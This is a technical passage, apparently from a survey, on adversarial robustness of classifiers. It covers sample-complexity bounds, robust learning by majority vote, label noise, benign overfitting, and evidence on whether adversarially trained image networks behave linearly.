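Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 6. Each coordinate of the training example is mostly noise, but the signal adds up across coordinates. The labelled score of a new example has mean 10,000 and standard deviation about 3,650, so the classifier misclassifies 0.3% of unperturbed examples. An adversary with ε = ½ lowers this score by half the ℓ1 norm of w. That norm is about 48,500, mostly because of the noise, so the attack lowers the score by more than 24,000.

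Averaging yx over several examples reduces the noise in the weights, and with it the power of the attack:

| Training examples | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.3% | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| Robust error at ε = ½ | over 99.9% | 92% | 14% | 0.1% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that the averaged classifier needs at most on the order of ε²√d examples for radii ε between about d^(−1/4)/4 and ¼. They also prove that any learner, linear or not, needs at least on the order of ε²√d/log d examples.

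The lower bound assumes that θ is random, with standard normal entries. After n examples, the learner has a best estimate z of θ. As far as the learner can tell, new + inputs are normally distributed around z, and new − inputs are distributed in the same way around −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the fixed shift from the earlier Gaussian proof can give both classes the same centre, so on average any classifier is wrong half the time. The entries of z have standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), which stays small until n is a sizeable fraction of σ², and σ² is of order √d.

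The logarithm and the constants make this bound weak in moderate dimensions. With d = 10,000 and σ = 6, it doesn't rule out learning from one example. With d = 100 million, σ = 60 and ε = ½, one example still gives a standard error of 0.3%, but even with 20 examples, every learner has an expected robust error of at least 49.9%.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) later related the extra data needed to the overlap between the classes. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise the result, the error in excess of the best possible falls like d/n, multiplied by the best possible robust error with an adversary and by the best possible standard error without one. In the earlier spherical example with a half-distance of 2 and ε = 1, those errors are 15.9% and 2.3%, so robust learning would take roughly seven times as many examples as standard learning, ignoring constants.

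### Two-valued features: a threshold changes the answer

The second model of Schmidt and colleagues, the Bernoulli model, resembles Nakkiran's example, except that the learner has to discover whether each feature tends to equal the label y or −y. The entries of θ are 1 or −1 at random, and each feature equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. As in the Gaussian model, one example is enough for an accurate linear classifier if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

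If d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each feature's sign matches the label 60% of the time. After we multiply each example by its label, two examples agree on a given feature with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Suppose a linear classifier takes its weights w = yx from one training example. On new examples, its score multiplied by the true label has mean 400 and standard deviation 100. The ℓ1 norm of w is 10,000, so an adversary who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.05 can lower that score by 500.

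| Classifier | Error without an adversary | Robust error at ε = 0.05 | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, one example | 0.003% | 84% | practically 100% |
| linear, average of four examples | practically 0% | 0.01% | practically 100% |
| linear, θ known | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 100% |
| threshold first, one example | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

The classifier in the last row replaces each input number with 1 or −1 according to its sign, then applies the same linear rule as the classifier in the first row. As in Nakkiran's example, this rounding undoes every attack with ε below 1, so its robust error equals its standard error.

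Two ReLU units per feature are enough to build the rounding into a network. At ε = 0.5, the function

φ(2x + 1) − φ(2x − 1) − 1

equals 1 whenever x is at least 0.5 and −1 whenever x is at most −0.5. The complete classifier is a two-layer network with 20,000 hidden units. It makes the same predictions as the linear rule on every unperturbed input and is constant on every ball, but its decision boundary is not a hyperplane.

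Schmidt and colleagues prove that learning a linear classifier with low robust error takes at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples when ε is below 3τ and τ is of order d^(−1/4). For larger ε, no linear classifier has low robust error, even with unlimited data.

The lower bound holds because each example gives little information about θ. When n is small, the learner's expected value for any θᵢ has magnitude at most of order τ√(n log d). New features are also only weakly related to θ, which adds another factor of τ, so the average labelled score is at most of order τ²√(n log d) ‖w‖₁. The adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁, so keeping the score positive requires n to be at least of order ε²/(τ⁴ log d), which is ε²d/log d for this choice of τ. At the radii where linear classifiers can succeed, ε is at most of order τ, and the requirement is again about √d examples.

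### Thresholds and sample size on real images

Schmidt and colleagues tested the threshold on MNIST, whose features are close to two-valued. They replaced a network's first layer with two fixed channels, φ(x − ε) and φ(x − (1 − ε)), and trained it on subsets of different sizes. The modified network needed significantly fewer images to reach the same robust accuracy. Even with ordinary training, it came close to the best published robustness of the time at ε = 0.1. The original network could have learned these channels, so fixing them only reduced its capacity. The change helped because the network no longer had to learn the right nonlinearity from data.

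On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no significant difference. A wide ResNet trained adversarially on the full dataset correctly classified almost all of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. The network could therefore fit the training balls well against this attack, but it generalised poorly.

Schmidt and colleagues had more than 600,000 training images for SVHN, so they could see the effect of sample size more clearly there. Standard accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The experiments agree with the theory that robustness takes more data, but they don't show whether the photographs behave more like the Gaussian or the Bernoulli model.

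### Robust learning by majority vote

For linear classifiers, choosing the hyperplane that fails on the fewest training balls gives low robust error with enough examples, because the VC dimension stays at d + 1. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for some other classes of model, even with VC dimension 1, no learner that outputs a member of the class can guarantee low robust error.

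Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proves that a majority vote avoids this problem. The learner draws many random samples from the training set with replacement, finds the classifier with the fewest robust errors on each, and takes the majority vote of these classifiers. If some classifier in the class has zero robust error on the distribution, the vote has a robust error of order v/n, where v is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples, plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky draw. The previous best guarantee needed a number of examples exponential in v.

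A single classifier fails on a ball if it is wrong at even one point, and different classifiers can be wrong at different points. Montasser shows that, for most new examples, only a small fraction of the classifiers are wrong at any given point of the ball. If that fraction is below half at every point, a majority vote of the classifiers is correct on the whole ball.

For linear classifiers, the vote uses about d hyperplanes, which makes it a two-layer network with threshold units. Its guarantee is of order d/n and depends on d and n in the same way as the lower bound for linear learners, so it does not show that nonlinearity saves much data here.

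For some other classes, the vote needs a number of classifiers that is exponential in v. Montasser proves that with fewer, the learner can fail no matter how many examples it has. The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest robust errors, which adversarial training of a network only approximates. When a network's VC dimension is larger than the number of training examples, the bound gives no guarantee.

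### Label noise and the choice of loss

If some labels are wrong, or the classes overlap, even the best hyperplane has a positive robust error, called OPT. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) bounds the robust error of a linear classifier trained adversarially on such data. The bound holds whichever labels are wrong, but it requires the inputs to be well spread out, as standard Gaussian inputs are. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

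| Loss | ℓ2 adversary | ℓ∞ adversary |
|---|---|---|
| convex, such as logistic | √OPT | d^(1/4) √OPT + √d OPT |
| sigmoidal | OPT | d^(1/4) OPT |

With OPT = 1%, the guaranteed ℓ2 bounds are about 10% for the logistic loss and 1% for the sigmoidal loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit in 3,072 dimensions, the logistic bound exceeds 100% and the sigmoidal bound is about 7%.

A rough calculation for the ℓ2 case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the weights have length 1/γ. Correctly classified balls have a noticeable logistic loss only if they come within about γ of the hyperplane. A fraction of order γ do, so they contribute about γ to the average loss. Misclassified balls have a loss of order 1/γ each and contribute about OPT/γ. The sum γ + OPT/γ is smallest at γ = √OPT, where it equals 2√OPT. A sigmoidal loss levels off for badly misclassified points, so their contribution stays of order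 OPT however long the weights are, but training with this loss is a non-convex problem.

### Benign overfitting

An adversarially trained network can also fit mislabelled points exactly, along with the balls around them, and this might ruin its robustness on new examples. Rice and colleagues (2020) observed robust overfitting on several image datasets, where the robust test loss rose during training while the robust training loss kept falling.

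*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) proves that overfitting can do negligible damage in very high dimensions. The inputs are yμ plus noise that is independent across coordinates, and a small fraction β of the labels may be wrong. A two-layer network is trained from small initial weights against an ℓ2 adversary whose radius is at most the length of μ. The robust training loss goes to zero, and the standard test error approaches β, about the lowest value the wrong labels allow. If the radius is small enough, the robust test error also approaches β.

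A linear example shows how fitting wrong labels can be harmless. Let the dimension d be 1,000,000, with standard normal noise and a mean μ of length 50. Ten of the 100 training examples are mislabelled, and the perturbation radius ε is 10. The classifier's weight vector is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its given label.

- *Mislabelled training points.* The noise in an input has a squared length of about 1,000,000. Through this term, the input raises its own labelled score by far more than the 200,000 by which the class mean lowers it. The classifier therefore reproduces the wrong label, and the point is about 74 from the hyperplane.
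- *New examples.* The noise of the training points is almost orthogonal to that of a new input and hardly affects it. A new input is on average 18.6 from the hyperplane, on the side of its true class, with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly every ball of radius 10 therefore lies wholly on the side of its true class.

The robust error on new examples is then almost exactly 10%, the fraction of labels that are wrong. Mislabelled training balls don't add to this error because new inputs are about 1,400 away from them. But when new inputs fall close to mislabelled training points, fitting the wrong labels throughout the training balls can make the classifier fail on the balls around those inputs too.

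Chen and colleagues (2023) reported benign overfitting in adversarially trained linear models. Wang and colleagues question this claim because the earlier analysis does not show that training reaches a small robust training error. If it does not, the model may not have fitted the wrong labels.

The paper's theorem requires the dimension d to be at least a constant times n² log n, where n is the number of training examples, and larger still for a strong adversary. Typical image data has far fewer dimensions. Two classes of CIFAR-10 contain 10,000 training images, which would require well over 100 million dimensions, but each image has only 3,072.

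## Are adversarially trained networks on real images close to linear?

Adversarially trained image networks are usually close to linear inside each perturbation ball, but the evidence suggests they are not linear across the whole input space. Several groups have measured the local effect since 2018, and their results agree. The evidence against global linearity is less systematic and comes from pictures of gradients and from networks that appear more robust than linear classifiers on similar tasks.

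### Curvature of the loss

The curvature of the loss at an image is how fast the loss's gradient changes as the image changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured it in a ResNet-18 before and after adversarial fine-tuning, which is short extra training on attacked images. At 100 random test images, they estimated the curvature along 3,072 perpendicular directions, one for each input value. A ReLU network's scores have zero curvature at almost every point, so they compared gradients at points a small distance apart. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

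Simple attacks then worked almost as well as complex ones. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

| Network | FGSM, one step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| after fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM finds the worst point of a ball if the loss is linear there, so a small gap between FGSM and PGD suggests the loss is locally linear. The gap fell from 38 points to 4. It was about 10 points at twice the radius for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, so the linear approximation is less accurate in larger balls.

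Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also calculated how curvature affects robustness when the loss is approximately quadratic. Let g be the gradient, ν the largest curvature in any direction, and c the increase in loss needed to change the prediction. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction has length at least

(‖g‖₂/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

With ‖g‖₂ = 1 and c = 1, this bound falls from about 1 when ν is near zero to 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. Curvature lets the loss rise faster than the gradient predicts, so a shorter perturbation can be enough.

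These measurements show that ordinary networks are more curved around the data than adversarially trained ones, although Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Linearity alone doesn't make a network robust, because a linear loss with a large gradient is still easy to attack.

In the fine-tuned network, most of the remaining curvature was along the gradient. Fine-tuning raised the cosine between the gradient and the direction of highest curvature from 0.43 to 0.90. For two random directions, the cosine would be about 0.02. For a linear two-class classifier with logistic loss, it is exactly 1, because the loss changes only along the classifier's weight vector w. The increase would therefore be expected if the network's scores had become nearly linear in the ball and most of the remaining curvature came from the loss function.

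### The largest deviation inside a ball

A more direct measure is γ(ε, x), the largest gap in the ball between the true loss and the loss predicted from the gradient at x. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* reports it for wide ResNets adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. γ was of order 10 when the training attack used one or two PGD steps, and of order 0.1 when it used four or more.

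A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Compared with that, a deviation of 0.1 is small, but a deviation of 10 is so large that the gradient is almost useless for predicting the loss elsewhere in the ball.

But even an exactly linear classifier can have a γ above 0.1. Suppose its labelled score is 3 and the strongest attack lowers the score to 0. The logistic loss rises from 0.05 to 0.69, but the linear estimate from the gradient is only 0.19, so the deviation is 0.5. Because γ includes the curvature of the loss function, it cannot measure exactly how far a network's scores are from linear.

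To test whether local linearity causes robustness or merely accompanies it, researchers have trained networks with a penalty on nonlinearity in place of the usual adversarial loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised changes in the gradient over a short distance. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* instead penalises γ together with the change in loss that the gradient predicts. The paper compares both methods with adversarial training on the same wide ResNet at 8/255:

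| Training method | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| curvature penalty | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| local-linearity penalty | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Both penalties produced robust networks, which is evidence that local linearity contributes to robustness. The penalised networks' accuracy fell by about 3 points between the weak and the very strong attack, compared with 8 for adversarially trained networks.

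### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training does not always make the loss locally linear. A network trained against single-step FGSM attacks can suddenly lose all its robustness to stronger attacks, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tracked local linearity during this failure by measuring the gap between the true loss at the FGSM point and the loss predicted from the gradient. In FGSM training, the gap jumped just as accuracy under PGD collapsed, within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). The gap stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, which uses a multi-step attack.

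The failure occurs because FGSM tests only one point of the ball. Suppose that, along the attack direction, the loss is 0.1 at the image, 5 halfway to the edge of the ball and 0.2 at the edge. FGSM jumps straight to the edge and misses the peak, so training does nothing to remove it. An attack with smaller steps can find it.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

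| Training method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random starting point | 78.0% | 50.8% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| FGSM with a linearity penalty | 79.4% | 55.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 78.0% | 50.1% | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 46.4% |

Li and Yu's own method, the linearity penalty, prevented the collapse and took about 45 minutes of training, compared with 22 hours for TRADES. The first row also shows why accuracy under FGSM is not a reliable measure of robustness, since the network with the highest accuracy under FGSM had zero accuracy under stronger attacks.

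### Counting linear pieces

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes an algorithm that finds exactly where each piece begins and ends along a straight line between two inputs. On lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images, three networks had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces.

They then counted the linear pieces along short lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to perturbed copies. Networks trained with PGD or DiffAI had up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary networks for the same change in input. The effect was strongest for DiffAI, which trains on computed bounds for the whole ball instead of on individual attacked points.

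The number of pieces is only a rough guide to linearity because it doesn't measure how much the slope changes from one piece to the next. The function |x| has only two pieces and is far from linear, but a function with 100 pieces whose slopes all lie between 1.00 and 1.01 is almost a straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared gradients. The gradient between a test image and its FGSM counterpart differed from the gradient at the test image by more than 250% on average. Because of this and the number of pieces crossed, they rejected the assumption that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same linear piece.

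### Gates that rarely switch

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) studies deep linearly gated networks, whose switching behaviour is easier to observe. Each unit in such a network has a gate that is open on one side of a hyperplane in the input space and closed on the other. The input affects the output only through these gates, so the output is practically constant inside a perturbation ball if no gate switches there.

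They trained fully connected networks with four layers of 128 gates on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and attacked them with 40-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. After adversarial training, attacks switched fewer gates than after ordinary training, and many of the gates' hyperplanes were further from the data. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from the images to a hyperplane was below 1 for every gate in the ordinary network but reached about 3 for some gates in the adversarially trained one. Disabling the gates with the largest median distances sharply reduced the adversarially trained networks' accuracy, with and without an attack.

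These results extend the earlier findings to another architecture, but they measure how rarely gates switch, not how linear the loss is.

Rao and colleagues also trained small gated networks on points in the plane labelled by quadrant, with opposite quadrants sharing a label. No straight line can separate these classes. Adversarial training produced a strongly nonlinear boundary, close to the ideal one along both axes, even though it placed the gates' hyperplanes further from the data than ordinary training did.

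### Why local linearity does not make a network linear

A locally linear network can have a different gradient in each ball. For example, take

f(x) = |x₁| − |x₂|

with + points at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), − points at (−1, 3) and (1, −3), and an ℓ∞ radius below 1. No ball reaches either axis, so f is exactly linear in each one.

| Point | Label | f(x) | Gradient of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | + | 2 | (1, −1) |
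| (−3, −1) | + | 2 | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 3) | − | −2 | (−1, −1) |
| (1, −3) | − | −2 | (1, 1) |

An attack can change f by at most 2ε, which is less than 2, so the network classifies all four balls correctly. But both classes have their mean at the origin, so no hyperplane separates even the unperturbed points. The network passes every test of local linearity, although its gradients on the two + balls are opposite.

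One way to test whether a two-class network is globally linear is to compute the gradient of its score f at many images and take the cosine between each pair of gradients. If f is linear, every cosine is 1. In 3,072 dimensions, unrelated gradients would typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. The gradient of the loss is less suitable because it changes sign with the label even when f is linear.

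A boundary-linear network can also have gradient cosines below 1, because only its decision boundary has to be flat. The network φ(x₁) − φ(x₂) with leaky slope 0.5 has gradient (1, −1) at (2, 1) and (1, −0.5) at (2, −1), and the cosine between these gradients is 0.95. One can test whether the boundary is flat by moving from each image to the nearest decision boundary and comparing the gradients there. This network's boundary is the line x₁ = x₂, where its gradient is always a positive multiple of (1, −1), so the cosines are 1.

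With ten classes, one compares the gradient of a score difference, such as cat minus dog, across images. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the same at every image, and each loss gradient is a weighted sum of the ten weight vectors. The weights in each sum add up to zero, so the loss gradients for all images lie in a space of at most nine dimensions.

Pictures of gradients suggest that adversarially trained image networks fail this test. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradient at individual images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gradients looked like noise in ordinary networks, but in adversarially trained networks they followed visible features of each image, such as the edges of the object. A linear classifier could not produce such gradients for thousands of different images, because its gradients are all combinations of the same nine independent patterns. This evidence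 is visual. A table of cosines between the gradients would measure how much they differ.

A version of the test that needs less compute adds the perturbation found for one image to other images of the same class. For a linear two-class model, the same perturbation is the strongest attack on every image of a class. If perturbations taken from other images are much weaker attacks than those found for each image itself, the network is not close to linear across the data.

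### Linear classifiers on pairs of classes

Comparing robust accuracy can also reveal nonlinearity. If an adversarially trained network has higher robust accuracy than any linear classifier, it cannot be boundary-linear.

Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish the MNIST digits 5 and 7. Ordinary training gave 92.1% accuracy on clean test images and 15.0% under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.2. Adversarial training gave 94.1% on clean training images and 76.1% on attacked ones. The published test accuracies for the adversarially trained classifier are 70.1% on clean images and 74.7% under attack. These cannot both be correct, because an adversary can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.

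The adversarially trained classifier relied on few pixels. An adversary with radius ε can cancel the contribution of any pixel whose average correlation with the label is below ε, and training gave such pixels no weight. But ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier, so 76.1% is not the limit for linear classifiers on this task.

*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) tests linear classifiers on two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Its method is a linear program that limits the ℓ1 norm of the weights to 1 and penalises labelled scores below 2ε. A score above ε already protects the whole ball, so 2ε is twice the necessary margin. On the digits 3 and 8, the resulting classifier withstood attacks clearly better than linear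 classifiers trained with FGSM, PGD or TRADES.

They also measured how often the classifiers were right after random perturbations. The average gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a ball that is correct everywhere counts as 100% and every other ball counts as zero or more. For the linear program, the averages were:

| Classes | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 and 1 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
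| MNIST 3 and 8 | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10 airplane and dog | 83.0% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10 cat and dog | 61.2% | 56.2% |

Robust accuracy may be far below these figures, since random noise is much weaker than an attack. Both radii are also larger than the usual 0.031 for CIFAR-10. Bertolace and colleagues report that an ordinary linear classifier is no better than chance at telling cats from dogs, even without an adversary. A ten-class linear classifier has to make the same distinction, so it would also do poorly on those images.

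The upper limit on robustness can be higher for more flexible classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues derived a limit that depends on a measure of how well a family of classifiers can distinguish the classes. On many datasets, they found this measure to be much larger for quadratic classifiers than for linear ones.

### How deep networks compare

Most of the published figures for deep networks cover all ten classes, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy instead of 50%. Many are high even though this task is harder. All the networks in the table were trained adversarially or, in the last row, with the local-linearity penalty.

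| Network | Task | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convolutional, Tsipras and colleagues | MNIST | 0.2 | 99.0% | 92.9% |
| convolutional, Tsipras and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 97.4% | 89.9% |
| gated convolutional, Rao and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 97.5% | 78.9% |
| gated fully connected, Rao and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 66.4% | 49.8% |
| wide ResNet, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 86.3% | 52.8% |

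At a radius of 0.2, the convolutional network correctly classified 92.9% of attacked images across ten digits, while the adversarially trained linear classifier correctly classified 76.1% across only two. This strongly suggests that the network's nonlinearity makes it more robust. This is not proof, because the attack may have missed some adversarial examples and a better linear classifier may exist. The gated fully connected network did much worse, so a nonlinear architecture does not guarantee high robustness.

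On MNIST, the useful nonlinearity may be very simple. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, report that one neural-network defence performed not much better than converting every pixel to black or white. A linear classifier on these black-and-white images is a useful second baseline. If it matches a network's performance, the network gains little from any nonlinearity beyond rounding each pixel.

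The CIFAR-10 figure dates from 2019. Prach and Lampert note that later work reached higher robust accuracy by training on additional images, including artificial ones. They also cite a 2024 study of ℓ∞ robustness which concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take an unreasonable amount of computing power.

### A three-step check

Comparisons between different tasks and training methods cannot settle whether a particular network acts like a linear classifier. The following check can be run on any dataset and network.

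**1. Compare the data margin with ε.** The convex programs described earlier give the largest margin of any hyperplane. Two quick upper bounds can make the full calculation unnecessary:

- The margin is at most half the distance between the closest two images with different labels.
- It is also at most half the distance between the average images of the two classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, no hyperplane can separate the balls if the averages differ by at most 16/255, or about 0.063, in every input value.

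If the margin is above ε, the best linear classifier gets every training ball right, so a network can be more robust only on new images. If the margin is ε or less, the best linear classifier may still fail on only a few training balls. A single image that appears under two labels makes the margin zero, so the calculation is worth repeating without such images.

A hyperplane may separate the unperturbed images using directions in which they barely vary. CIFAR-10 has many such directions that carry information about the classes, and small perturbations can hide this information. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions with the most variance, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network reached about 85% test accuracy. The 1,024 directions with the least variance hold 0.02% of the total and still allowed 39% accuracy.

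A network may still fit the balls when the linear margin is small. One of Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks was certifiably correct throughout the ℓ2 balls of radius 1 around nearly all CIFAR-10 training images.

**2. Comparison with a strong linear baseline.** The baseline should be the most robust of several linear classifiers, since robustness depends heavily on the training method. Its robust accuracy on the test images can be calculated exactly. If the network's attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, the linear calculation must do the same, moving each pixel to whichever end of its allowed range lowers the score. This limit matters a great deal on MNIST, because most pixels are black and can only become brighter.

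If the network's accuracy under attack is no higher than the linear baseline's exact robust accuracy, the network is accuracy-equivalent to a linear model on those images. If its accuracy is higher, the attack may have been too weak. A certificate can rule out this equivalence if it guarantees that the network has a higher robust accuracy than the best linear classifier.

**3. The network's predictions can be compared with the linear classifier's on perturbed inputs**, using random points in the balls, attacks on the network and attacks on the linear classifier. Agreement on clean images is weaker evidence that the network is close to linear, because two classifiers that are each 95% accurate on a two-class task must agree on at least 90% of images.

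The baseline from step 2 may not be the right classifier for this comparison, because the network's boundary could be flat but in a different place. It is therefore better to train a second linear classifier to imitate the network's predictions on perturbed inputs, then search each ball for points where the two disagree. If many disagreements remain far from the linear classifier's boundary, that hyperplane does not describe the network well. The gradients at the network's boundary then show whether another hyperplane could.

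| Robust accuracy | Predictions on perturbed inputs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| network no better than the linear baseline | match a linear classifier | consistent with a flat boundary near the data |
| network no better than the linear baseline | match no linear classifier | accuracy-equivalent, but not boundary-linear |
| network provably better than every linear classifier | cannot all match a linear classifier | neither accuracy-equivalent nor boundary-linear |

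In the four-point example, the two classes have the same average, so the margin is zero. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four balls right, while the network gets all four. Any linear classifier must therefore disagree with the network somewhere in at least one ball, even though the network is exactly linear inside each ball.
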